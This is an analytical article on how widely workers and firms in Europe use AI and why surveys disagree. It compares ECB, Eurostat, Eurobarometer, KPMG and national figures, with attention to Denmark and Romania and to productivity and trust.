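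Workers' use of AI closely tracked their jobs' exposure to it. In the least exposed fifth of jobs, 1.5% of workers used AI, compared with nearly 25% in the most exposed fifth. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure was associated with a rise of 10.1 percentage points in AI use, or 4.9 points among workers with similar skills, computer use, workplaces and industries.

The gender gap in AI use was widest in the jobs most exposed to AI, where men were 7.5 percentage points more likely to use it than women in the same occupations. There was no clear difference in the least exposed jobs.

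AI use rises with exposure much more in some countries than in others. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure went with a rise in use of about 16 percentage points in Norway but only about 2 points in Romania and Portugal. Few Romanians used AI at work in 2024 even in jobs where it could have helped them a lot, so Romania's shortage of such jobs cannot be the only reason for its low rate.

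Countries with a steeper rise also had higher overall use, with a correlation of 0.89. Henseke takes this as a sign that some countries have better conditions for using AI in exposed jobs. He argues that the relationship is not automatic, because use could rise by the same number of points in every occupation. But the correlation would also appear if use grew by the same proportion in every occupation. If use trebles from 2% to 6% among cleaners and from 10% to 30% among lawyers, the gap between them widens from 8 to 24 points without any special advantage for lawyers.

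Henseke then compared the rise in each country with other national characteristics. The rise correlated most strongly (0.88) with the share of workers who use a computer all or almost all of the time. This makes sense, since someone who rarely uses a computer at work has little opportunity to use a chatbot there.

The table shows how other characteristics correlated with the rise once he took account of computer use.

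| National characteristic | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Share of workers who had training in the past year | 0.49 |
| How much work involves problem-solving and other abstract tasks | 0.41 |
| Employees' influence over decisions at work | 0.19 |
| Economic output per worker | 0.04 |
| Share of workers with higher education | −0.13 |
| Share of self-employed workers | −0.18 |

Only the first two are clearly different from zero. Exposed jobs do not lead to more AI use in a richer country than in a poorer one with the same computer use.

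Henseke's study and the one by Bick and colleagues measured different things, so their results on training can differ without contradicting each other. Bick and colleagues asked individual employees about AI training. Henseke measured how common workplace training of any kind is in a country, and related it to the link between exposure and use, not to the overall number of users. A country where firms routinely train their staff may be quicker to adopt new tools even if AI courses make little difference.

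Henseke found that, within countries, employees in exposed jobs were more likely to use AI if their employer consulted them on objectives and let them influence important decisions. But AI use in exposed jobs was not clearly higher in countries where employees had more influence. None of his national measures covers trade unions, collective bargaining or employment protection, so his results do not show whether these speed up or slow down the use of AI.

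Henseke thinks his findings point to individual skills and the content of jobs, while Bick and colleagues emphasise the employer. The two explanations are compatible. Henseke had no measure of whether employers encouraged AI use, so he could not test the effect of encouragement against that of skills. Bick and colleagues did not ask how much say employees had in decisions.

### Why these results do not establish causes

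When economists write that encouragement "explains" 80% of a gap, they mean that encouragement differs between the countries and that people who receive it use AI more. AI use in Italy would not necessarily rise to the American level if Italian managers encouraged it more.

AI use could also lead to encouragement, for example if a firm starts to promote AI because half its staff already use it. Employees who use AI every day are also more likely to notice and remember that their manager recommended it. Bick and colleagues cannot rule out either possibility, because they asked the same people about encouragement and use in the same questionnaire.

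Employers may also promote AI where it is most useful. Two people can both count as office workers in manufacturing, though one writes reports in English and the other checks delivery notes. If only the first one's manager encourages AI, she may use it more because of her work rather than the encouragement. Controlling for broad occupations and industries removes only part of this problem.

The mix of occupations raises a similar difficulty. A country may have many programmers because its firms adopted earlier digital technology quickly, and those firms may now be adopting AI for the same reasons. The number of programmers would then both contribute to AI use and reflect the other factors that drive it.

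Henseke found that, among people who use computers at work, AI users were 13 points more likely than similar non-users to say technology had removed some of their tasks, and 10 points more likely to say it had created new ones. This comparison could be misleading, because people whose jobs were already changing may have been the first to try AI.

To separate the two, Henseke used differences in AI use predicted from an occupation's exposure and from how common AI was in the country. He found no clear effect on either kind of change, but his estimates are imprecise. For new tasks, the estimated effect of moving from no workers using AI to all workers using it is 10 points, with a margin of error of about 32 points either way, so a large effect is still possible.

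An experiment could settle whether managers' encouragement leads workers to use AI. A company with many branches could pick half of them at random, have the managers there promote AI, and some months later compare how many workers use it in the two groups. Without such an experiment, encouragement remains a strong predictor of AI use and a plausible cause of it.

### Reported time savings

According to Cyprus Mail, the median AI user in the ECB's survey reported saving three hours a week, or about 7.7% of median working time. Human Progress' *AI Use Reaches a Majority of Workers in Europe*, which reprints part of the ECB's post, describes the distribution as highly skewed, with most users reporting moderate savings and a small number reporting very large ones.

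The time saved depends on the task. People who use AI to write or correct computer code reported saving almost eight hours a week, but only about 8% of workers use it for this. More common uses, such as looking up information and editing text, save much less time.

The ECB's economists also estimated the saving across all workers. Only 48.8% of workers both used AI and saved time with it, so the estimate is

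0.488 × 7.7% = 3.8%

of working hours. The calculation is only approximate, because it multiplies a median. If five users save 1, 2, 3, 4 and 15 hours, the median is 3 hours but the average is 5, and the total depends on the average. With a few very large savings in the data, 3.8% probably understates what workers reported in total.

Bick and colleagues found lower figures. They asked users how many extra hours the same work would have taken the previous week without AI. 22% had saved less than an hour, 21% one hour, 40% two or three hours, and 17% four hours or more. The median user saved two or three hours, close to the ECB's result.

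Across all workers, time savings came to 2.3% of working hours in the US and between 1.0% (France) and 1.8% (UK) in the European countries. These figures are lower than the ECB's partly because fewer people in the survey used AI. Bick and colleagues also made cautious assumptions, counting "less than 1 hour" as zero and "more than 4 hours" as five.

All these figures rely on workers' guesses about how long their work would have taken without AI. Someone who had AI draft a report cannot know how long it would have taken to write alone, and may forget the time spent correcting the draft. Bick and colleagues therefore compared their results with eight experiments and similar studies, in which AI raised productivity by 5% to 96%, with an average of 31%. In their own survey, each hour spent using AI saved 0.6 hours, so people did in one hour what would otherwise have taken 1.6. They consider this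 60% gain broadly in line with the experiments. It is within the range but about twice the average, which could mean that workers exaggerate, or that they use AI mostly for the tasks where it helps most.

Workers may also save time without producing more. A consultant who finishes a report an hour early may start on the next one, check the first more carefully, or go home. Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses* reports that in the ECB's June 2026 survey, 56% of people who used AI at work said they completed more work and 47% said their work was better. Those who did not complete more work most often blamed the time spent checking and correcting the AI's answers.

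Estimates of how much AI will add to productivity range from 0.1% to 3.4% a year over ten years, according to Cyprus Mail. Separate ECB research puts the gain for the euro area at about 0.35 percentage points a year. The ECB also estimates that workers already save 3.8% of their working hours with AI. At 0.35 points a year, productivity would take about 11 years to rise by that percentage.

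## AI in firms: official figures and the October 2026 Eurobarometer

In early 2025, 20% of EU firms with at least 10 employees used AI, up from 7.7% in 2021. These figures come from the enterprise survey, Eurostat's yearly survey of how firms use information technology. Use has kept growing, reaching 37% in Germany and 59% in Denmark in 2026.

A Eurobarometer survey from October 2026 reported AI use at 42% of small and mid-sized firms. This is compatible with the official figure of 20%, because the survey is more recent and also counted some management software that does not necessarily contain AI.

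### What counts as a firm that uses AI

National statistical institutes questioned 157,000 firms in the first quarter of 2025, according to Bick and colleagues, who used the results alongside their own survey of workers. Agriculture, mining, finance and public services are outside the survey's scope. The institutes try to reach the person in charge of IT or, in a small firm, the owner or managing director. That person ticks which of eight kinds of AI the firm uses:

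- analysing written language
- converting speech into a form computers can process
- generating text, speech or computer code
- generating pictures, video or sound
- recognising objects or people in images
- machine learning for data analysis
- automating workflows or helping with decisions
- letting machines such as robots and drones move by themselves

A firm that ticks at least one box counts as an AI user, so a 12-person law office where one secretary dictates letters to a computer counts the same as a carmaker that uses autonomous robots throughout its factory.

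The list leaves less doubt about what AI means than a general question would, but Eurostat changed it in 2025 by adding an item on pictures, video and sound. A firm that used AI only to make images for its website in both years would have counted as a non-user in 2024 and a user in 2025. The new item was the second most commonly ticked in 2025, so its addition may explain part of that year's rise. But Bick and colleagues point out that such tools had improved greatly since 2024, and fewer firms may have used them then.

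Nearly all the growth since 2021 came in 2024 and 2025. The share of firms using AI was 8.1% in 2023, according to Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026), and rose to 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. The most common use in 2025 was analysing written language, at 11.8% of firms, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*.

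### National differences

Markeviciute gives the EU's rise since 2021 as 12.3%, but it is 12.3 percentage points, which is a relative increase of 160%. Ranking countries by percentage-point rise can give the opposite order to ranking them by relative increase. The table uses Markeviciute's figures for 2025 and the changes she reports since 2021. The 2021 shares are the 2025 figures minus those changes.

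| Country | 2021 | 2025 | Rise in points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 23.9% | 42.0% | 18.1 | 76% |
| Finland | 15.8% | 37.8% | 22.0 | 140% |
| Sweden | 9.9% | 35.0% | 25.1 | 253% |
| Belgium | 10.3% | 34.5% | 24.2 | 235% |
| Luxembourg | 13.0% | 33.6% | 20.6 | 159% |
| **EU** | **7.7%** | **20.0%** | **12.3** | **160%** |
| Cyprus | 2.6% | 9.3% | 6.7 | 258% |
| Greece | 2.6% | 8.9% | 6.3 | 242% |
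| Bulgaria | 3.3% | 8.6% | 5.3 | 160% |
| Poland | 2.9% | 8.4% | 5.5 | 192% |
| Romania | 1.4% | 5.2% | 3.8 | 278% |

The gap between Denmark and Romania grew from 22.5 to 36.8 percentage points, as Denmark gained almost five times as many points as Romania. But Romania's share grew faster in relative terms, nearly quadrupling while Denmark's rose by about three-quarters. Denmark's share was 17 times Romania's at the start of the period and 8 times at the end.

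Bick and colleagues conclude that the early leaders are pulling further ahead. The standard deviation of the national rates rose from 4.9 points in 2021 to 10.0 in 2025. The pattern is not as clear in relative terms, since the rates in Sweden and Belgium grew about as fast as those in Greece and Cyprus.

Denmark's figure for 2021 is also odd. B.T.'s *Danske virksomheder bruger i stigende grad kunstig intelligens* (2026), a Danish news report, gives the official share for 2023 as 15%. That would mean more than a third of the Danish firms that used AI in 2021 had stopped using it by 2023, which is hard to believe. Firms may have understood the questions differently in the two years. The share then rose by 27 points between 2023 and 2025, so Denmark's 18-point rise since 2021 understates how fast use has grown recently.

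Firms in richer countries generally use AI more. This helps explain why Greece and Cyprus are near the bottom of this ranking, though 44% of people in each country used generative AI in 2025, well above the EU average. Most of those people used it privately, which the enterprise survey does not cover. Use at work correlates more closely with the figures for firms (0.73 across 33 countries).

### Results for 2026

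There is no EU-wide figure for 2026 yet, but several national statistical offices have released their own. The German figures below come from Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the Finnish from Tilastokeskus' *Tekoälyteknologioita käytti 55 % yrityksistä vuonna 2026* (2026), and the Latvian from Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026). B.T. reports the Danish figures.

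| Country | 2025 | 2026 | Rise in points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 42% | 59% | 17 | 40% |
| Finland | 38% | 55% | 17 | 45% |
| Germany | 26% | 37% | 11 | 42% |
| Latvia | 12.2% | 18.5% | 6.3 | 52% |

The four countries' increases differ widely in percentage points but are similar in relative terms. If the EU's share also grew by between 40% and 52%, it would now be between 28% and 30%. That is only a rough guess from four countries, though one of them is the EU's largest economy.

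AI use grew faster among firms in Norway, which is outside the EU. Almost half of them used AI in 2026, up from three in ten a year earlier, according to Digi.no's *KI brukes i nesten alle hjem og i fem av ti bedrifter*. That is a rise of almost 20 percentage points, compared with about 10 points a year between 2023 and 2025.

Dutch national figures show an even larger rise, but they are not comparable with Eurostat's. *AI-gebruik bedrijven ruim verdubbeld, sterkste toename in mkb* (2026), a release from the Dutch statistical office CBS, reports that four in ten firms used AI, more than twice the share a year earlier. The 2025 share must therefore have been about 20% or less, whereas Eurostat's figure for Dutch firms with at least 10 employees was about 34%. CBS presumably also counts smaller firms and the self-employed. Much of the Dutch growth came from the use of AI to generate text, which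 rose from 8% to 28% of firms.

### Firm size

Large firms use AI far more than small ones. In Latvia, 62.9% of large firms, 28.8% of medium-sized firms and 15.3% of small firms used AI in 2026. In Norway, eight in ten large firms used AI, compared with four in ten small ones. In *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, a working paper for the chambers of commerce association Eurochambres, Colajanni (2026) found that smaller firms lagged behind in every country she studied.

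Most firms are small, and Eurostat counts each firm once regardless of its size. The share of firms using AI is therefore lower than the share of employees who work for firms that use AI. Suppose a country has Latvia's rates of AI use for each size class and the following mix of 100 firms.

| Size | Firms | Employees per firm | Firms using AI | Employees in firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 81 | 20 | 12.4 | 248 |
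| Medium | 17 | 100 | 4.9 | 490 |
| Large | 2 | 600 | 1.3 | 755 |
| All | 100 | 45 on average | 18.5 | 1,492 of 4,520 |

Only 18.5% of firms use AI, but 33% of employees work for one that does. Not all of those employees use AI themselves.

AI use also varies by industry. In Finland, 96% of firms in publishing, telecommunications and IT services used AI in 2026, compared with 32% in construction. Management may also affect whether firms use AI. Bick and colleagues cite a British official survey from late 2023 in which 2% of firms in the bottom tenth for management practices used AI, compared with 20% in the top tenth. Better-managed firms were still more likely to use AI when the British statisticians compared firms of similar size, age, industry and region.

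### What holds firms back

In Eurostat's report, firms most often named a lack of skills as an obstacle to using AI (70.3%), followed by uncertainty about legal consequences and concerns about data protection. The 70.3% is probably a share of firms that had considered AI and decided against it, rather than of all firms, since firms that have never considered AI would have no particular obstacle to report.

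A lack of skills stands out less in the October 2026 Eurobarometer. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reports that 50% of firms named high investment costs, 49% legal uncertainty and 48% a lack of expertise. These shares are too close to rank. Cost may be a bigger worry in this poll because the poll left out the largest firms, which can spread the price of a new system over thousands of employees.

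### The October 2026 Eurobarometer

The poll covered small and medium-sized enterprises and "mid-caps", which are somewhat larger. The 42% figure covers firms that use AI or algorithmic management, and another 21% plan to. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) describes algorithmic management as digital systems that help managers organise work or make decisions about tasks, schedules, performance and staffing. Such systems only sometimes use AI, so a restaurant that fills its weekly rota with a simple program could count as a user in this poll but not in the enterprise survey.

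This broader definition probably explains part of the difference between 42% and 20%, and growth since early 2025 explains another part. For example, if 29% of firms now use AI and another 13% use only management software without AI, the poll's figure would be 42%, but the actual split is unknown.

The sizes of the firms surveyed are a less likely explanation. Leaving out large firms should lower the result, but only slightly because there are so few of them (from 18.5% to 17.6% in the example with 100 firms). Very small firms, if the poll included them, would probably lower it further. The result could still have been higher if the pollsters interviewed a disproportionate number of medium-sized firms and didn't correct for it. Neither EUbusiness nor The Brussels Times gives the sample size, the interview method or any national results, so it is impossible to check this or work out a margin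 of error.

Among the firms that use these systems, 47% use them for customer service, 36% to monitor performance and productivity, and 30% for logistics, planning and staff scheduling. EUbusiness describes the 36% as a share of "the interviewed enterprises", but The Brussels Times' account, in which these are shares of users, must be right. If only 42% of firms use the systems at all, 47% of all firms cannot use them for customer service. As a share of all firms, those that monitor performance this way come to

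0.42 × 36% = 15%

Most users called their use limited and experimental. Finnish official figures also suggest that many firms use AI informally. Only 27% of Finnish firms have written rules for using AI, so at least half of those that use it have none.

Three-quarters of the surveyed firms expect AI and algorithmic management to improve the quality of jobs, yet 49% do not trust these systems with decisions about staff. If all firms answered both questions, at least 24% hold both views. These firms may have different tasks in mind, such as leaving dull paperwork to software and dismissals to a manager. The firms report that only 2% of decisions are fully automated. These are the firms' answers, and their employees may take a different view of software that monitors their performance.

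### How wording changes the result

Eurostat asks firms which kinds of AI they use, then what they use them for, such as marketing, accounting, research or production. Production includes finding defects in products or predicting when a machine will need repair. A furniture maker that has ChatGPT write its advertisements is using AI for marketing, not production. Only 4% of EU firms used AI for production in 2025. On average across European countries, the share using it for any business purpose was five times as high.

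This difference can reverse comparisons with the United States. Until November 2025, the US Census Bureau asked firms only whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", and 7% did in early 2025. The EU figure for production alone was 4%, so American firms were ahead on that measure, but they seem far behind when their 7% is compared with the EU's overall rate of 20%.

Bick and colleagues estimate that 34% of American firms used AI for any purpose, based on the relationship between the two measures in Europe. When the Census Bureau broadened its question, only 17% said they did. One possible reason is that the bureau asks a single general question with a few examples, while firms reading Eurostat's list may recall uses they would otherwise overlook. The American question also covers only the previous two weeks.

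Surveys of executives produce much higher figures for AI use. In one cited by Bick and colleagues, 65% of German firms used AI, compared with 26% in Eurostat's 2025 survey. The executives first answered questions about their personal use of AI, which may have led some to count it as their firm's. The results also gave more weight to firms with more employees, and large firms may have been overrepresented in the sample.

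In a Romanian survey, the share of firms using AI varied widely with the definition of use. *6 din 10 firme din România folosesc AI* (Tătaru, 2026) reports that more than 60% of firms with at least 10 employees used AI in some form, but 13.5% used it regularly and only 3.3% had built it into their processes. In 56% of the firms that used AI, it reached fewer than a quarter of employees. The survey had 1,003 respondents and ran from 30 June to 28 July 2026, according to ACTMedia's *AI use widespread among Romanian companies, but integration remains superficial* (2026).

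Eurostat's figure for Romania a year earlier was 5.2%. Growth cannot explain much of the difference between that and 60%, because use would have had to rise about twelvefold, while in Latvia it rose by about half. In the enterprise survey, where firms in both countries answered the same questions, Denmark's rate was eight times Romania's. Comparing the Romanian 60% with Denmark's official 59% would therefore wrongly suggest that the two countries are level.

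### AI use and productivity

Bick and colleagues also examined whether productivity grew faster in industries where more firms use AI. They combined the enterprise survey with official productivity data for industries in 29 European countries. In simplified form, their model is

growth = country effect + industry effect + β × AI adoption + remainder

The country effect accounts for anything that raises or lowers growth across a whole country, such as a recession. The industry effect does the same for an industry across all countries. The coefficient β then depends on whether an industry that uses more AI than expected for its country and type also grows faster than expected.

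The estimates of β lie between 0.2 and 0.5, so ten points more AI adoption went with 2 to 5 points more cumulative productivity growth over the periods studied, 2019 to 2024 and 2022 to 2024. If AI use were 30 points higher in IT than in construction in one country, but only 10 points higher in another, IT's lead over construction in productivity growth would be 4 to 10 points larger in the first country.

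To test whether these industries were already growing faster before AI use in firms took off, Bick and colleagues ran a placebo check, repeating the same analysis for 2015 to 2019. A strong association in those years would have suggested an older advantage, because later AI use could not have caused it. They found only a small association that chance could explain.

The check cannot rule out causes that arose after 2019. During the pandemic, for example, some industries moved sales and meetings online, which could have raised their productivity and made it easier for them to adopt AI later. Firms whose productivity is growing may also have more money to spend on AI. Bick and colleagues therefore do not call the association causal, and stress how short the period of widespread AI use has been. Only about 8% of EU firms used AI in early 2023, so AI can hardly have caused much of the growth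 between 2019 and 2022.

The size of the association is another reason for caution. If it were entirely causal and held for the whole economy, the 12.3-point rise in AI use since 2021 would have added between 2.5 and 6 points to EU productivity. At the rate of 0.35 points a year given in ECB research on the euro area, AI would add only 1.4 points in four years.

Some evidence links AI use to productivity growth. In US industries where the share of workers using AI was 10 percentage points higher, productivity growth between 2019 and 2025, measured against the industry's earlier trend, was 3.7 percentage points higher. Colajanni also found a positive association in Europe, strongest for image recognition and process automation. Bick and colleagues found no clear link between AI adoption and changes in employment.

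### The 75% target for 2030

The EU wants at least 75% of firms to use AI, cloud services or big data by 2030, according to the Slovak news report *Eurobarometer ukázal častejšie využívanie AI v podnikoch v EÚ* (Teraz.sk, 2026). Cloud services are storage, software or computing power rented over the internet, and big data means the analysis of very large data sets. As worded, the target counts firms that use any one of the three. The EU is therefore closer to the target than the 20% of firms using AI suggests, because many firms that do not use AI rent software or storage online.

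In Finland, 85% of firms used cloud services in 2026, so the country already exceeds the 75% target regardless of how many of its firms use AI. If the target were for AI alone, even Denmark would be 16 points short.

Latvia is further from the target. In 2026, 50.1% of its firms paid for cloud services, 6.1 percentage points more than a year earlier. At that pace, the share would reach 74.5% by 2030, and counting firms that use AI or big data without the cloud could put Latvia past the target.

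## Why polls disagree: the case of Denmark and Romania

Denmark and Romania are at opposite ends of Eurostat's 2025 ranking, with 48.4% of Danes and 17.8% of Romanians using generative AI. But Romania ranked above Denmark in a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, with 62% of Romanians and 57% of Danes using AI tools at least every few months (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*).

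Two Romanian polls from 2026 also found high use. INSCOP Research's *Barometrul Informat.ro* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,100 adults, found that 57.5% used AI at least a few times a month and 41.6% never did. AtlasIntel polled 2,002 adults for the Edge Institute, according to Agerpres' *Eight in ten Romanians say gov't implements digitalisation too slowly (survey)* (2026). According to Bursa's *Peste opt din zece români folosesc AI*, 16.9% of them did not use AI at all, which means about 83% did.

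| | Eurostat | Gillespie and colleagues | INSCOP Research | AtlasIntel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When | Mostly April to June 2025 | November 2024 to January 2025 | 2 to 6 March 2026 | 17 to 21 June 2026 |
| How people answered | Face to face, by telephone or online | Online | By telephone | Online |
| What counts as use | Creating content with generative AI in the last three months | Intentional use of AI tools at least every few months | Use of anything based on AI at least a few times a month | Any use of AI tools |
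| Denmark | 48.4% | 57% | Not covered | Not covered |
| Romania | 17.8% | 62% | 57.5% | 83% |

The KPMG survey and Eurostat also rank other countries differently. In the KPMG survey, Latvia (72%) and Italy (60%) are ahead of Denmark. Across the fourteen EU countries that appear both in that survey and in the earlier table of Eurostat's rates, Spearman's rank correlation is −0.01. Fourteen countries are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the two rankings clearly differ.

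### What counts as AI

The KPMG survey asked respondents how often they "intentionally use AI tools, including generative AI tools", and told them to leave out AI that works in the background, as in email filters and search engines. Using a voice assistant would count, but it might not in Eurostat's survey, which covers only generative AI. INSCOP's question about "platforms, technologies or applications" based on AI is broader still, and some respondents may have thought of a navigation app.

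Broader wording should raise the figure in both countries. But the KPMG figure is only 8.6 percentage points above Eurostat's in Denmark, compared with 44.2 points in Romania. Romania also had more non-users whom a broader question could turn into users, so a fairer comparison is the share of Eurostat's non-users who would have to count as users in the KPMG survey:

Denmark: (57 − 48.4) / (100 − 48.4) = 17%

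Romania: (62 − 17.8) / (100 − 17.8) = 54%

If the wording had as large an effect in Romania as the largest it could have had in Denmark, the KPMG survey would have found less than 32% in Romania. Romanians might understand "AI tools" more broadly than Danes do, but poor translation is unlikely to be the reason, because professional translators put the questions into each language and others translated them back into English as a check.

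### Frequency and dates

Someone who uses AI every four months could count as a user in the KPMG survey but not in Eurostat's. Across the 47 countries in the KPMG survey, at most 15% of respondents chose "every few months". If that was also true in Romania, excluding these respondents would still give a rate of 47%.

The missing time limit matters even less in AtlasIntel's poll. Only 6.9% of its AI users said they used AI a few times a year, and excluding them lowers Romania's rate of AI use from 83% to 77%.

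The survey dates make the KPMG result harder to explain. KPMG's interviews ended months before most of Eurostat's began, and AI use was rising fast at the time. *The use of AI is increasing* (Elbrønd, 2026) reports that private use of generative AI in Denmark rose from just under 33% in October 2023 to almost 62% in December 2025. Other things being equal, the KPMG figures should therefore be lower than Eurostat's.

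The date is a better explanation for the two polls from 2026. But even if Romania had matched the largest national rise reported so far, Latvia's 23 points in a year, it would have gone from 17.8% to about 41%. That is still 17 points below INSCOP's figure and 42 below AtlasIntel's.

### Who answered

The KPMG respondents came from online panels. Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge that such panels tend to overrepresent educated, urban, young and affluent people in emerging economies, which in their classification include Romania. In their survey, 56% of Romanian respondents had a degree, compared with 45% of Danish respondents.

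Education alone cannot explain the Romanian result, however. Lucau and colleagues break down Eurostat's data by age and education and find that 42.7% of highly educated Romanians aged 25 to 64 used generative AI. A sample made up entirely of such people would fall 19 points short of 62%. Even among highly educated Romanians under 25, only 57.6% used it.

The same breakdown gives a rough idea of how much the extra graduates matter. Among Romanians aged 25 to 64, 11.9% of those with medium education and 2.6% of those with low education used generative AI. With the KPMG sample's mix of education levels, Eurostat's rate would be

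0.56 × 42.7% + 0.40 × 11.9% + 0.04 × 2.6% = 29%

The same calculation for Denmark gives 49%, almost exactly Eurostat's actual rate. The KPMG survey found a rate 8 points higher, perhaps because of its wording. Those 8 points equal 16% of the people in Denmark whom the calculation leaves as non-users, and the table counts the same proportion of Romania's remaining non-users as users.

| | Denmark | Romania |
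|---|---|---|
| Eurostat's rate | 48% | 18% |
| With the KPMG sample's education levels | 49% | 29% |
| With 16% of the remaining non-users added | 57% | 40% |
| KPMG survey's rate | 57% | 62% |

Education and wording together would thus account for about half of the 44-point difference between the two surveys in Romania, leaving 22 points unexplained.

Age and place of residence explain little of the gap. The Romanian respondents in the KPMG survey were 47 years old on average, and 23% were 65 or over. In Eurostat's data, only 22.3% of Romanian city residents used generative AI, so even a sample drawn entirely from cities would fall far short of 62%.

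AtlasIntel's result is even harder to attribute to education, because 80% of its respondents without a degree used AI. Among all its respondents, 81.7% of those aged 60 to 69 used AI, compared with 68.5% of those in their fifties. In Eurostat's data from a year earlier, 3.8% of Romanians aged 55 to 74 used AI.

### What else could fill the gap

The KPMG survey's panel members, like respondents to the Eurobarometer's online poll, may be more at ease with technology than other people of the same age and education. AtlasIntel also finds its respondents online, by "random digital recruitment", according to Stiripesurse.ro's *Romanians wish for a more digitalised state*, a report on an earlier round. Its questionnaire was largely about digital public services, which 77.6% of respondents had used in the past year. People with little interest in the subject may have been less likely to finish it.

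Excluding people who never go online makes little difference by comparison. In 2025, 88.7% of Romanians aged 55 to 74 and 99% of those aged 16 to 34 had used the internet at some point, according to Stiripesurse.ro's *89.1pct of Romanian households have access to the Internet (statistics)*. Even if only 88.7% of all Romanians were online, Eurostat's figure would rise only from 17.8% to 20% when calculated for internet users alone.

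Online recruitment cannot fully explain the disagreement, because INSCOP polled by telephone and still found 53% of rural Romanians using AI, compared with 11.8% using generative AI in Eurostat's 2025 data. A year's growth in use and INSCOP's broader question explain part of that difference. People who agree to a telephone interview may also be more open to technology than those who hang up. Some respondents may exaggerate their use to seem up to date, while others may conceal it.

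Eurostat may have missed some AI users in Romania, as it probably did in Italy. But the evidence for Denmark's lead over Romania is stronger than the evidence for the reverse, partly because the face-to-face Working Conditions Survey also found little AI use in Romania. The 62% figure is probably more accurate for Romanians who join online panels than for Romanians in general.

### Trust in AI and in institutions

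In their October 2026 comparison of the two countries, Lucau and colleagues ask whether people who trust their institutions more also trust AI more. The KPMG survey measured trust in AI as willingness to rely on its output and share information with it, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 is neutral. The figures on trust in institutions come from a spring 2026 Eurobarometer survey.

| | Denmark | Romania |
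|---|---|---|
| Tend to trust the national government | 59% | 31% |
| Tend to trust the national parliament | 67% | 25% |
| Tend to trust the legal system | 90% | 45% |
| Average trust in AI (1 to 7) | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Think current AI laws and safeguards are adequate | 36% | 47% |

Danes trust their institutions far more than Romanians do, but their trust in AI is no higher. This may be because people judge AI by how well it works and is controlled, which has little to do with their opinion of parliament. In the KPMG data from all 47 countries, confidence in AI's developers and regulation was the strongest predictor of trust in AI.

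The extra graduates may explain part of Romania's small lead, since people with a university education generally trust AI more. When Gillespie and colleagues accounted for education and age, the overall pattern of differences between countries in their survey remained. That check could not correct for other differences between panel members and the population.

Romanians also appear less trusting when asked a different question. In INSCOP Research's poll, 24.3% of Romanians had a great deal or quite a lot of trust in information from AI, while 45% in the KPMG survey were at least somewhat willing to trust AI. In a 2024 Eurobarometer, 86% of Danes but only 55% of Romanians viewed robots and AI at work positively.

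Lucau and colleagues also conclude that higher use of AI does not go with higher trust in it. They combine Eurostat's figures on use with KPMG's trust scores, but 62% of KPMG's Romanian sample used AI. Within the KPMG survey, Romanians were slightly ahead of Danes on both use and trust. The apparent mismatch therefore depends on combining two surveys that reached different kinds of Romanians.

Danish data collected over time avoid that problem. According to Elbrønd, private use of generative AI nearly doubled in Denmark while trust in it stayed largely unchanged.

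### From countries to individuals

Even if the national figures were exact, they would not show whether the people who trust AI are the ones who use it. Inferring individual behaviour from group averages is called the ecological fallacy. The table shows how this inference could mislead in two hypothetical countries resembling Denmark and Romania.

| | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
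| People who trust AI | 40% | 45% |
| Use among those who trust it | 60% | 30% |
| Use among those who do not | 40% | 8% |
| Overall use | 48% | 18% |

In both Denmark and Romania, people who trust AI are more likely to use it. More people trust AI in Romania than in Denmark, but fewer use it. Something else, such as jobs or digital skills, keeps use low in Romania, both among people who trust AI and among those who don't.

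Testing whether trust in AI is linked to its use requires data on individuals. In the KPMG survey, the correlation between a person's trust in AI and their use of it was 0.48. This supports a link, but the figure pools 47 countries, including India and Nigeria, where trust and use are both very high, so part of the correlation may reflect differences between countries. Lucau and colleagues cite a Danish study of individuals in which experience with generative AI was unrelated to trust. They found no comparable study for Romania.

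Comparing two countries can disprove a universal rule, such as that trust in AI is always higher where more people use it, but it cannot show what is typical. The result also depends heavily on which two countries a researcher picks. Norway and Finland both have much higher AI use than Romania in Eurostat's data, at 56% and 46%. But Norway's trust score of 4.4 is above Romania's 4.1, while Finland's 3.2 is the lowest of all 47 countries. Comparing Romania with Norway therefore suggests that trust rises with use, while comparing it with Finland suggests the opposite.

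Denmark and Romania also differ in income, education, occupations and much else, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause of the gap in use. Lucau and colleagues think digital skills and opportunities to use AI at work or in education fit the figures better than trust does. Romania's rate is 43% of Denmark's for private use but only 19% for work and for education. This fits their explanation but does not prove it, since a lack of interest in AI could also keep people from using it at work.

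### Attitudes elsewhere in Europe

For the nine-country survey that Dessewffy describes, the pollster Mandate questioned nearly 14,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and seven continental European countries, an average of about 1,550 per country. Half of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 35% of continental Europeans. Men were more positive than women in all nine countries.

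Dessewffy does not say when Mandate conducted the survey or how it found its respondents, and the method seems to have affected the results here too. In Spain, 65% said they used an AI chatbot every week, while only 54.8% in the country's official 2026 survey had used generative AI at least once in three months.

Weekly use was much lower in Britain, at 37%, and was 47% in the United States. Dessewffy writes that people in the two English-speaking countries use AI the least and attributes this to scepticism. But Americans and Britons had the highest rates of AI use at work in Bick and colleagues' survey.

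If Mandate's continental samples contained too many keen AI users, they may also have understated the share of people on the continent who think AI does harm. The 11-point gap between Britain and the continent is too large to be chance, but differences in how the pollster recruited people in each country could have contributed to it.

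## Hidden use and records from AI companies

Surveys can also undercount AI use because some people don't report it. In the Euronews article, Markeviciute suggests that some EU countries accept using AI for work and study, while in others it may still be taboo, so people there report very little of it. Hungary's figures, the most extreme she cites, probably result from a fault in the data, but her explanation could apply to other countries with low rates, such as Romania and Italy.

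### How much people would have to hide

If some users deny using AI, a survey finds

reported use = true use × (1 − *h*)

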